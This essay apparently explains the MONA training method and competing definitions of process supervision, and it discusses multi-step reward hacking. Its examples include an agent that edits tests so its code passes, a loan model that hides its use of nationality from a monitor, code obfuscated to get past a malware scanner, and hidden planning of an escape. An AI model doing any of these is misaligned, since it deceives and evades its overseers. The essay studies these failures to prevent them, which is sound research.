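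The researchers then changed where the approval came from. A frozen model, which training does not alter, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, since the summary got no credit for what the trained model did next. But the hacking came back, and nationality again affected the decisions, because the trained model could still gain approval by writing summaries that led the frozen model to the rewarded decision.

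One could call this a single-step hack, because the trained model contributes only the summary. It arose because approval now depended on a later result, so the model could gain approval by influencing that result. The researchers found something similar under ordinary training, where the model first learned a hack that also worked with a frozen decision maker and later a better one that relied on its own trained decisions.

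Math-Shepherd's rollout labels have the same structure, since they score a step by what happens when another model continues from it. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out Math-Shepherd's method and similar ones as sources of approval, and their blog post also excludes process rewards that developers have "reverse-engineered from outcomes". Step scores can therefore fail MONA's test even when they are detailed, cover every step and are used to train the policy with γ at 0.

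### Six ways to build approval

Overseers can predict results without observing them. The paper lists six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. To compare them, we can return to the programming agent that edits the tests so that any program passes, and assume the overseer doesn't notice this effect.

| Source of the approval | What probably happens to the edit |
|---|---|
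| 1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help | Low approval, because the overseer's own plan has no use for it |
| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Low approval, unless the overseer sees a good reason for it |
| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | Possibly high approval, if the forecasters expect the tests to pass and don't explain why |
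| 4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | High approval, because the overseer's program passes the altered tests |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | High approval, if the simulator includes the tests |
| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the calculation of ordinary training | High approval, exactly as in ordinary training |

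The researchers think the second way will often be right, and they used it in their main experiments. The first is safer but restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan, and judging a plan is usually easier than making one and carrying it out. The frozen model in the loan task corresponds to the fourth way.

The ranking comes mostly from argument. The experiments cover only a few points on the scale, and Farquhar and colleagues leave the rest to future work. The third way also shows that avoiding real results isn't enough. A market can forecast a hack's success as well as a simulator can, and the authors agreed in the discussion of the blog post that a market may approve a strategy no individual understands.

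The rule also allows the overseer to see the immediate consequences of an action, and prohibits only information about what happens later. In the same discussion, Shah recommended that the overseer of an agent that uses a computer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

### Limits that the researchers admit

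MONA does not address single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected output, though the penalty for long code made this a poor strategy. Setting γ to 0 also would not stop a policy from restating the question if a process reward model scores the restatement above a correct line of working.

The method therefore depends on what counts as one step. A step could be a click or a whole day's work, and an agent could complete a hack within a day-long step. The researchers advise making steps small enough that overseers can judge them accurately and that an agent can't do unacceptable harm in one. This could severely restrict a very capable system.

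MONA also tends to score lower on the training reward, because it isn't maximising the total. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have given it little approval. A MONA agent won't learn excellent strategies that nobody understands, but it can still outperform its overseer by working faster or by proposing good ideas that the overseer can recognise but would not have had.

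MONA doesn't guarantee that a model won't carry out a multi-step hack. A series of actions that each look best to the overseer may happen to add up to one. A model may also have acquired goals of its own, reason about its future, and choose an action that commits it to pursuing those goals later, even though MONA doesn't reward this.

Because of these drawbacks, the researchers did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and to fix reward hacks as they found them. Shah said in the blog discussion that there was not yet much serious reward hacking. The researchers made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor may teach a model to evade it, which the researchers compared to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

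### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

The researcher Richard Ngo argued against this kind of training in a 2020 essay, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. His two main complaints were that it makes supervision much harder and that its safety benefits are unclear.

Supervision is harder because someone has to predict the value of each action. AlphaGo's developers needed only a program that could determine who had won. To train AlphaGo with approval, they would have needed to know how good each move was before AlphaGo had learned to play that well. Ngo estimated that this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. A speech or a business idea is also easier to judge once the audience has reacted or the company has opened.

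Against the safety benefits, he gave a short mathematical argument. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose an action has an approval of 0.9 and the best action after it has 0.8. With γ = 1, the reward for the first action is 0.1. An ordinary agent can then collect 0.1 now and 0.8 later, or 0.9 in total, the same as the approval. An ordinary agent trained on R therefore has the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on M. If one of them has to plan far ahead to do well, so does the other.

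The argument is sound, but it doesn't make the two methods interchangeable in practice. Constructing R requires already having the approval for every action, and there is then little reason to convert it into a reward and make the agent work out the credit again. Every policy is also the best policy for some reward, so equivalence to reward maximisation is little evidence of how dangerous a policy is. The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence the training process, but much of the case for MONA concerns agents that can.

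The MONA experiments don't refute Ngo's formula, because they used the same rewards for both methods rather than equivalent ones. They do show that the horizon can determine whether an agent hacks a given set of faulty rewards. Developers would usually face this choice of which horizon to use with the rewards they have.

Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda for AI spread through the book. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the book is going. A detailed prediction includes the propaganda, which may sway the supervisor and earn the paragraph more approval. A vague prediction avoids this, but a supervisor who can only make vague predictions can't train an agent for work that depends on details, such as building a rocket.

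The frozen-model experiment supports his concern, since approval based on what would actually happen next did bring the hacking back. Defenders of myopic training reply that people can judge actions without tracing all their consequences. If a boat in a racing game goes round in circles to collect points, a person will disapprove of the turns without forecasting the final score. Defenders also argue that a small error in approval is less likely than a small error in reward to make a disastrous plan score well, because the overseer would have to approve the plan's steps one after another. The overseer could also have AI help, such as several models debating an action before a judge decides, which may make the overseer stronger than the agent.

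It remains unclear whether such an overseer can be strong enough to train a very capable agent without being open to manipulation. Both sides accept that an agent trained on one step at a time can still think more than one step ahead.

### Whether step and outcome rewards can be mixed

Some people in online discussions of AI safety have argued that step rewards and outcome rewards are each acceptable alone, but that developers should not combine them. A model rewarded only for the outcome has no reason to disguise its written reasoning, so people can read it and look for bad plans. A model rewarded only for its steps has no reason to pursue the outcome by bad means. With both rewards, a model may get the most reward by pursuing the outcome by any means that work and making the steps look good.

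The ordinary training in the loan task fits this description, since the model satisfied the monitor and used nationality anyway. But the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentioning nationality, and the result was much the same. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. Combining the rewards may still encourage concealment, but this case doesn't show that it does.

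Step rewards alone aren't safe either if training adds them up. An agent could spend its first turn winning the overseer's trust and then get higher approval for the next ten. One reply to the original argument therefore says that step rewards alone are safe only if each step is trained only on its own reward.

In its programming task, MONA combined a judge's score for the tests with an outcome reward for the program, and the model did not learn the multi-step hack. The mixture was harmless there because the outcome reward for the program was not passed back to the tests. Shah makes a similar distinction in the blog discussion, where he calls the use of process-based feedback and the decision not to "propagate rewards backwards in time" partly independent choices.

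### Work since the paper

Farquhar and colleagues computed approval in the gridworld from a policy known to behave well, which a real developer wouldn't have. Heath, an independent researcher, repackaged the gridworld code and tested learned approval instead. Heath trained one small model to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack, then used the difference between their predictions as approval.

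The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that mostly fails also has little opportunity to hack. Heath acknowledges this and adds that most results come from single runs. Heath's method also needs examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise the hack. The experiment mainly shows that whether MONA is useful can depend on the quality of the approval.

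Farquhar and colleagues said in the blog discussion that the core team had moved on to other work, and that they hoped others would test MONA on more realistic tasks. Some research on language-model agents has since gone in the opposite direction from MONA. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that revises the value of each step after the outcome, to help agents learn from a single reward at the end. *TRCA* (2026) describes this method and a related one that relabels failed attempts, and presents them as a way to judge fewer steps explicitly. MONA's rule would exclude this kind of approval because each step's score uses knowledge of the outcome.

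### The four questions

| | Ordinary training on the programming task | MONA on the programming task | MONA with a frozen model on the loan task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score attach to? | The tests, then the program | The tests, then the program | The summary, then the decision |
| Who gives the score? | A language model for the tests, a program that runs them for the code | The same | For the summary, a program that checks the frozen model's decision |
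| Does it use what happened afterwards? | Not for the tests | Not for the tests | Yes, the summary's score depends on a later decision |
| How far back does training carry it? | From the program to the tests | No further than the step itself | No further than the step itself |

The tests got the same scores in the first two columns, and the version that hacked differs from the one that didn't only in the last row. In the third column, training carried nothing back to earlier steps, but the score already reflected the outcome. An agent stops gaining from a hack it prepares now and completes later only if the answers to the last two questions are both "no".

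## Which cases count as process supervision

Researchers regularly call Math-Shepherd's model a process reward model, but MONA's rules exclude its scores as a source of approval. The disagreement is about the term "process supervision", which has at least three current definitions, rather than about how Math-Shepherd works.

The definitions share a history, which probably makes them easier to confuse. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit. They give most of the credit for its ideas to Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, the first author of DeepMind's grade-school study. OpenAI's researchers cite the essay, and MONA's designers thank Uesato for conversations about process supervision.

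### Three definitions

The broadest definition of process supervision is feedback on every step. Lightman and colleagues describe it as feedback "for each intermediate reasoning step" and value step labels because they show where a solution went wrong. In Jia and colleagues' formal definition, the learner sees the reward for every step, but the word "reasoning" does not appear.

Ought has a more demanding definition, under which process-based systems rest on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A system could clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each paper is a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that fail and summarise the rest. People can judge how well the system does each step without finding out whether the supplements worked. Ought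 compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar launches to rely on, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

Ought gives two reasons for supervising reasoning in this way. Many important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over several decades, have no outcome that anyone can measure in time. And if training never rewards outcomes, a system has no outcome measure to game.

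Christiano's definition, which is about timing, requires that the reward for an action not depend on "the consequences of executing that action". The reward comes from an overseer's evaluation, perhaps made after reading a justification or a debate. This can be called a foresight reward. Christiano gave the definition in an online exchange that appears on the LessWrong page *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*. He was discussing how to train a model to reproduce quickly what a slower process of written reasoning can achieve. He thought foresight rewards would be about as safe as imitating that process and more likely to produce a competitive model.

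Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, got the idea mainly from Christiano. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, reports Karnofsky's version after a long discussion with him. The AI thinks in a box, without live internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. People judge a small share of the proposed steps before they are carried out, and training adjusts only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous step. Training therefore never adjusts the AI's thinking in response to the real-world consequences of that thinking.

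Karnofsky intends foresight rewards to keep training from encouraging gradual manipulation. An AI might do something slightly manipulative that nobody notices, get rewarded for the better results, and then go a little further each time. He doesn't intend these rewards to stop an AI that behaves well throughout training and then suddenly turns on its developers. Byrnes later added a note that the idea is now also called MONA.

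### The cases side by side

AI judges have two rows in the table because the answers differ. In the last column, "action" means whatever the method scores: a line of working in the mathematics cases, a move in NetHack, or a whole reply when the judge gives one score per response.

| Case | Step feedback | Reasoning supervision | Foresight reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's PRM loop | Yes | Mostly | Nearly |
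| OpenAI's PRM | Yes | Mostly | It trained no policy |
| Step scores from final answers | Yes | No | No |
| AI judges, a score for each part | Yes | If the judge assesses the reasoning | Not as usually trained |
| AI judges, one score per response | No | No | Yes, in a single turn |
| Motif | Yes | No | No |
| MONA | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the approval |

DeepMind's PRM loop would get a plain "yes" in every column, except that final answers had some influence on the PRM's training.

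The same is true of OpenAI's PRM, whose annotators knew the right answers. Their instructions even required some foresight, since they were to label a correct step positive only if it also made progress towards the solution. The researchers mostly discarded this information when they counted neutral steps as positive.

Ought describes a question-answering system that breaks its work into searches, extracts and summaries. If people teach the system how to search, Ought calls it process-based. If the system instead learns whichever searches lead to highly rated answers, Ought places it between process and outcomes, because nobody supervises the searches directly. Math-Shepherd's steps are readable, but it resembles the second version because it learns which steps lead to right answers.

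The "no" for Math-Shepherd under foresight reward is easier to dispute. With γ at 0, the method fits the wording of Christiano's definition, because once the reward model is trained and fixed, its score for a line doesn't change with what the policy writes next. But excluding such scores, as Farquhar and colleagues do, better fits the definition's purpose, because Math-Shepherd's model has only learned to predict what happens after a step. A human teacher has also learned from past outcomes which steps tend to cause trouble, but has other standards too and can reject a step that has always worked.

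AI feedback on a whole response can be a foresight reward, even though it gives only one score and so isn't step feedback. For example, if a judge compares two replies to a customer with a late order before anyone sends them, the customer's reaction can't affect the score. The reaction can affect the reward if the developers wait for the customer's rating, or if training adds up scores over a ten-turn conversation. In the second case, an early reply could earn credit for steering the customer towards questions that are easy to answer well.

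Waiting for consequences before judging advice can have advantages. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal to show judges a simulated outcome of an AI's advice, so that they don't reward flattery that sounds good at the time. The researchers would rather have judges rely on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving the judges more help.

MONA's "yes" covers only the approval. In the programming task, the program's score came from executing it on the tests. MONA allows this because the result is immediate and counts only towards the program. MONA is marked "partly" under reasoning supervision because its experiments differ. In the programming task, a judge read the tests as a separate piece of work, but in the gridworld the approval was a number computed from another policy, with no reasoning to read.

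### Motif rewards many small outcomes

Motif looks like process supervision at first sight, because a language model's judgments produce frequent and mostly sensible rewards during play. The order of events shows the difference. In the notation of Klissarov and colleagues, the agent takes action a_t, the game moves to state s_(t+1), and the agent then receives

r_(t+1) = R(o_(t+1))

where o_(t+1) is what the agent observes in the new state.

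Motif gives step feedback in Jia and colleagues' sense, since the learner gets a number at every step, even if many are 0. It would fail a literal reading of OpenAI's wording, which mentions reasoning steps. It isn't reasoning supervision, because the agent writes no reasoning and Llama 2 judges only messages. Klissarov and colleagues see judging only messages as an advantage, because the judge doesn't have to understand the game's controls. Motif also isn't a foresight reward, because it scores the state that an action produced and then also credits the action with later rewards.

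So Motif is best described as a dense reward for many small outcomes. Using an AI judge doesn't change this. People comparing the same messages would produce the same kind of reward, and Ought explicitly accepts "human-like" feedback as a substitute for human feedback. Llama 2 could have provided reasoning supervision if it had read and judged an agent's written plans. Using preferences as the feedback doesn't matter either, since a judge can compare two plans as easily as two results.

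MaestroMotif, the successor to Motif that trains separate skills, comes a little closer to reasoning supervision because people describe each skill in words. Eric Drexler proposed a similar design, a collection of AI services with clearly defined roles, each of which still learns from its results. Ought places this design between process and outcomes.

### When the consequence is immediate and certain

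Scoring the result of an action is sometimes the same as scoring the action. Suppose an action always has the same immediate effect, so that the next state is s′ = f(s, a). A reward for the next state is then

R(s′) = R(f(s, a))

which depends only on the present state and the action, so a judge could have given it in advance. If an agent is standing on a key and picking it up never fails, approving "pick up the key" and paying for "you now have a key" come to the same thing.

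Byrnes applies the strict version even in such cases. He describes an AI that writes each email as if the world will end just before it presses Send and its boss will then judge the draft. The fact that Dr X will receive the email matters to the AI only because the boss may take it into account.

For most emails, the strict and lenient versions would give the same rewards. They differ when an immediate result would surprise the judge. In NetHack's oracle task, a judge who hears that a hallucinating agent wants to press Enter has little reason to approve, but one who then sees the oracle appear on the screen might well be pleased. Hiding even immediate results therefore protects against actions whose effects look better than they are, but the judge will sometimes approve a click that does nothing.

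Motif therefore fails to qualify as a foresight reward mainly because its training sums over future rewards. Many moves in NetHack have predictable effects, so for those moves it hardly matters that Motif scores the result. But even if every move were predictable, moves would still get credit for later events.

### A version of Motif with foresight rewards

Klissarov and colleagues introduce their method, Motif, with an example of a key and a locked door, similar to the earlier key-and-door task. Llama 2 has enough commonsense knowledge to rate picking up the key favorably before it is needed, but three things about Motif would have to change for it to count as process supervision.

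1. Llama 2 would have to judge proposed actions. It would need a description of the situation and of the action, such as "there is a key on the floor, and the agent is about to pick it up", before the game carries the action out.
2. Training would have to set γ to 0, so that each action earns only its own approval.
3. The reward for opening the door would have to go. MONA's more lenient rule would let it stay, but only as credit for the last move.

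The second change is needed even if every judgment is sensible. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for picking up the key, 0.8 for each step towards the door, 0.9 for opening it and 0.1 for dropping the key. The agent holds the key, the door is two steps away, ten moves remain, and opening the door ends the game. If training adds up the approvals, going straight to the door earns 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.5, while dropping the key and picking it up again five times earns 5 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 5. With γ at 0, the agent compares only the 0.8 for stepping towards the door with the 0.1 for dropping the key, so it walks to the door.

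Most NetHack screens carry no message, so Motif's judge can't rate most moves. Ordinary training still works because it passes the reward for the key back to the steps that led there. With γ at 0, those steps would earn nothing, and the agent would never learn to walk to the key. To teach that, the judge would have to rate almost every move, including many that look equally good. The result would be MONA applied to NetHack, and it would lose much of what made Motif practical, because Motif's judge needs only short messages and can ignore the controls.

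### Hidden thinking behind each step

Byrnes initially rejected the idea of process supervision because each visible step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen. In his example, an AI has to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. It thinks, prints a step of its plan, thinks again and prints another step. He writes that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game", because the AI could spend the first stretch of thinking planning an escape and then print whatever step helps it escape.

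The objection is most serious for reasoning supervision, whose appeal is that people know how the system reached its answer. Ought would respond by limiting how much unseen computation and memory a system has between steps, which leaves less room for hidden plans. Byrnes agrees this would reduce the danger but doubts that such a limited AI could do much useful work.

Foresight rewards don't depend on readable thoughts. Under Karnofsky's version, an AI may think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose an email, as long as it has no contact with the world in the meantime. Byrnes came to accept that this solves the limited problem it addresses. He still worries about what training encourages during those five hours, including planning ahead and anticipating what the auditors will like. An AI that becomes good at this may also develop goals that extend beyond the next audit.

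If every step is the outcome of something smaller, whether a method counts as process supervision depends on what one treats as a single action. If the action is the whole solution to a mathematics problem, even DeepMind's answer filter satisfies Karnofsky's rule, because the model writes its solution in the box and the filter checks the answer before anyone uses it. The final answer is only the last line of the text, so rewarding it doesn't reward any effect on the world.

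That result is fair if the worry is that training might reinforce dangerous behaviour, since writing out a sum isn't dangerous. It would be misleading for an agent that repairs software, because each command changes a real computer before the next one runs. The table counts each line as an action, to treat mathematics like these longer tasks, in which earlier steps can make later ones possible.

### What counts as executing an action

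In his reply to Christiano, michaelcohen accepted the definition "in a sense" but wanted a stricter reading of what it means to execute an action. Suppose an AI proposes a plan to launch a new product, and the overseer discusses the plan with a large group of people and AI assistants before giving a reward. Although nobody has launched the product, the plan has already influenced everyone in the discussion, so michaelcohen would say the AI has executed an action in the environment of that conversation.

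This matters because a plan has many chances to sway people during a long discussion, and the AI gets its reward after they have been swayed. On the stricter reading, several of the more elaborate sources of approval that MONA permits, such as a research project to evaluate one action, would no longer count as foresight.

No method can fully satisfy the harsher reading, because a reward has to depend on the judge's reaction, which is a consequence of what the AI wrote. MONA's theorem still leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval. A workable definition has to exempt the judging but limit its length and scope. michaelcohen thought an AI that was short-sighted even within the overseer's conversation would be safe enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, but he did not know how short-sighted it would have to be.

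### Which differences predict the results

Every case except whole-response feedback gives a judgment before the task ends, which often speeds up learning. The benefit seems to grow with the length and difficulty of the task. It was small or absent in grade-school arithmetic, clear in competition mathematics, and decisive on NetHack's harder descent tasks. Knowing that a method gives step feedback is enough to predict this pattern.

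The Qwen team's comparison of human labels with Math-Shepherd's showed that a reward model's ability to find mistakes depends more on reasoning supervision. But approving the reasoning doesn't guarantee progress. Early in OpenAI's data collection, annotators judged alternative next steps as each solution was written, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made almost no progress.

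Foresight rewards matter most for multi-step reward hacking. In MONA's experiments, this hacking appeared when a step's credit depended on later results, either directly or because the approval depended on them. Motif's agent hacked the oracle task even though its step rewards were sensible, as expected from its place in the table.

How well step-level feedback works depends less than one might expect on whether the judge is a person or a model. OpenAI's small reward models learned well from a larger model's labels, although human labels did better than an AI judge's in the Qwen team's tests. In all the methods, the judge can be wrong about a single step. For example, PURE's policy got high scores for writing "Thank you", and foresight rewards would not have prevented that.

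### Conclusions that don't carry over

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" and cite Ought's essay in support. Ought's argument is about systems whose training doesn't optimise for outcomes. OpenAI's process reward model gives feedback on each step and provides most of what reasoning supervision requires, but a developer can still combine it with a reward for the final answer and set γ to 1. The safety argument then no longer applies, even though the training still uses a process reward model.

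Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger of combining step feedback with outcome rewards by imagining an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware. A scanner checks all outgoing code and penalises the agent for malicious code. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the profit still counts towards the steps that produced it. With MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, because the overseer would see no use in it. The agent gets step feedback from the scanner in both cases, so that feedback can't explain the difference.

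Carrying conclusions over in the other direction is also a mistake. Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision improved performance, and they call this a negative alignment tax. Byrnes expects foresight rewards to impose a very large alignment tax on advanced AI, possibly so large that the AI could achieve nothing significant. He assumes that such AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and he allowed that the tax might be zero or negative for the systems of 2023.

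Byrnes argues that the judge has to know the project well. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is an excellent question. The AI is optimising only for the auditor's approval, so the auditor must be able to pick out this proposal from thousands that sound just as sensible. OpenAI's annotators had a much easier job, because they looked for errors in short solutions and knew the right answer. Byrnes's auditor has to recognise the most useful next step in a project that nobody has finished.
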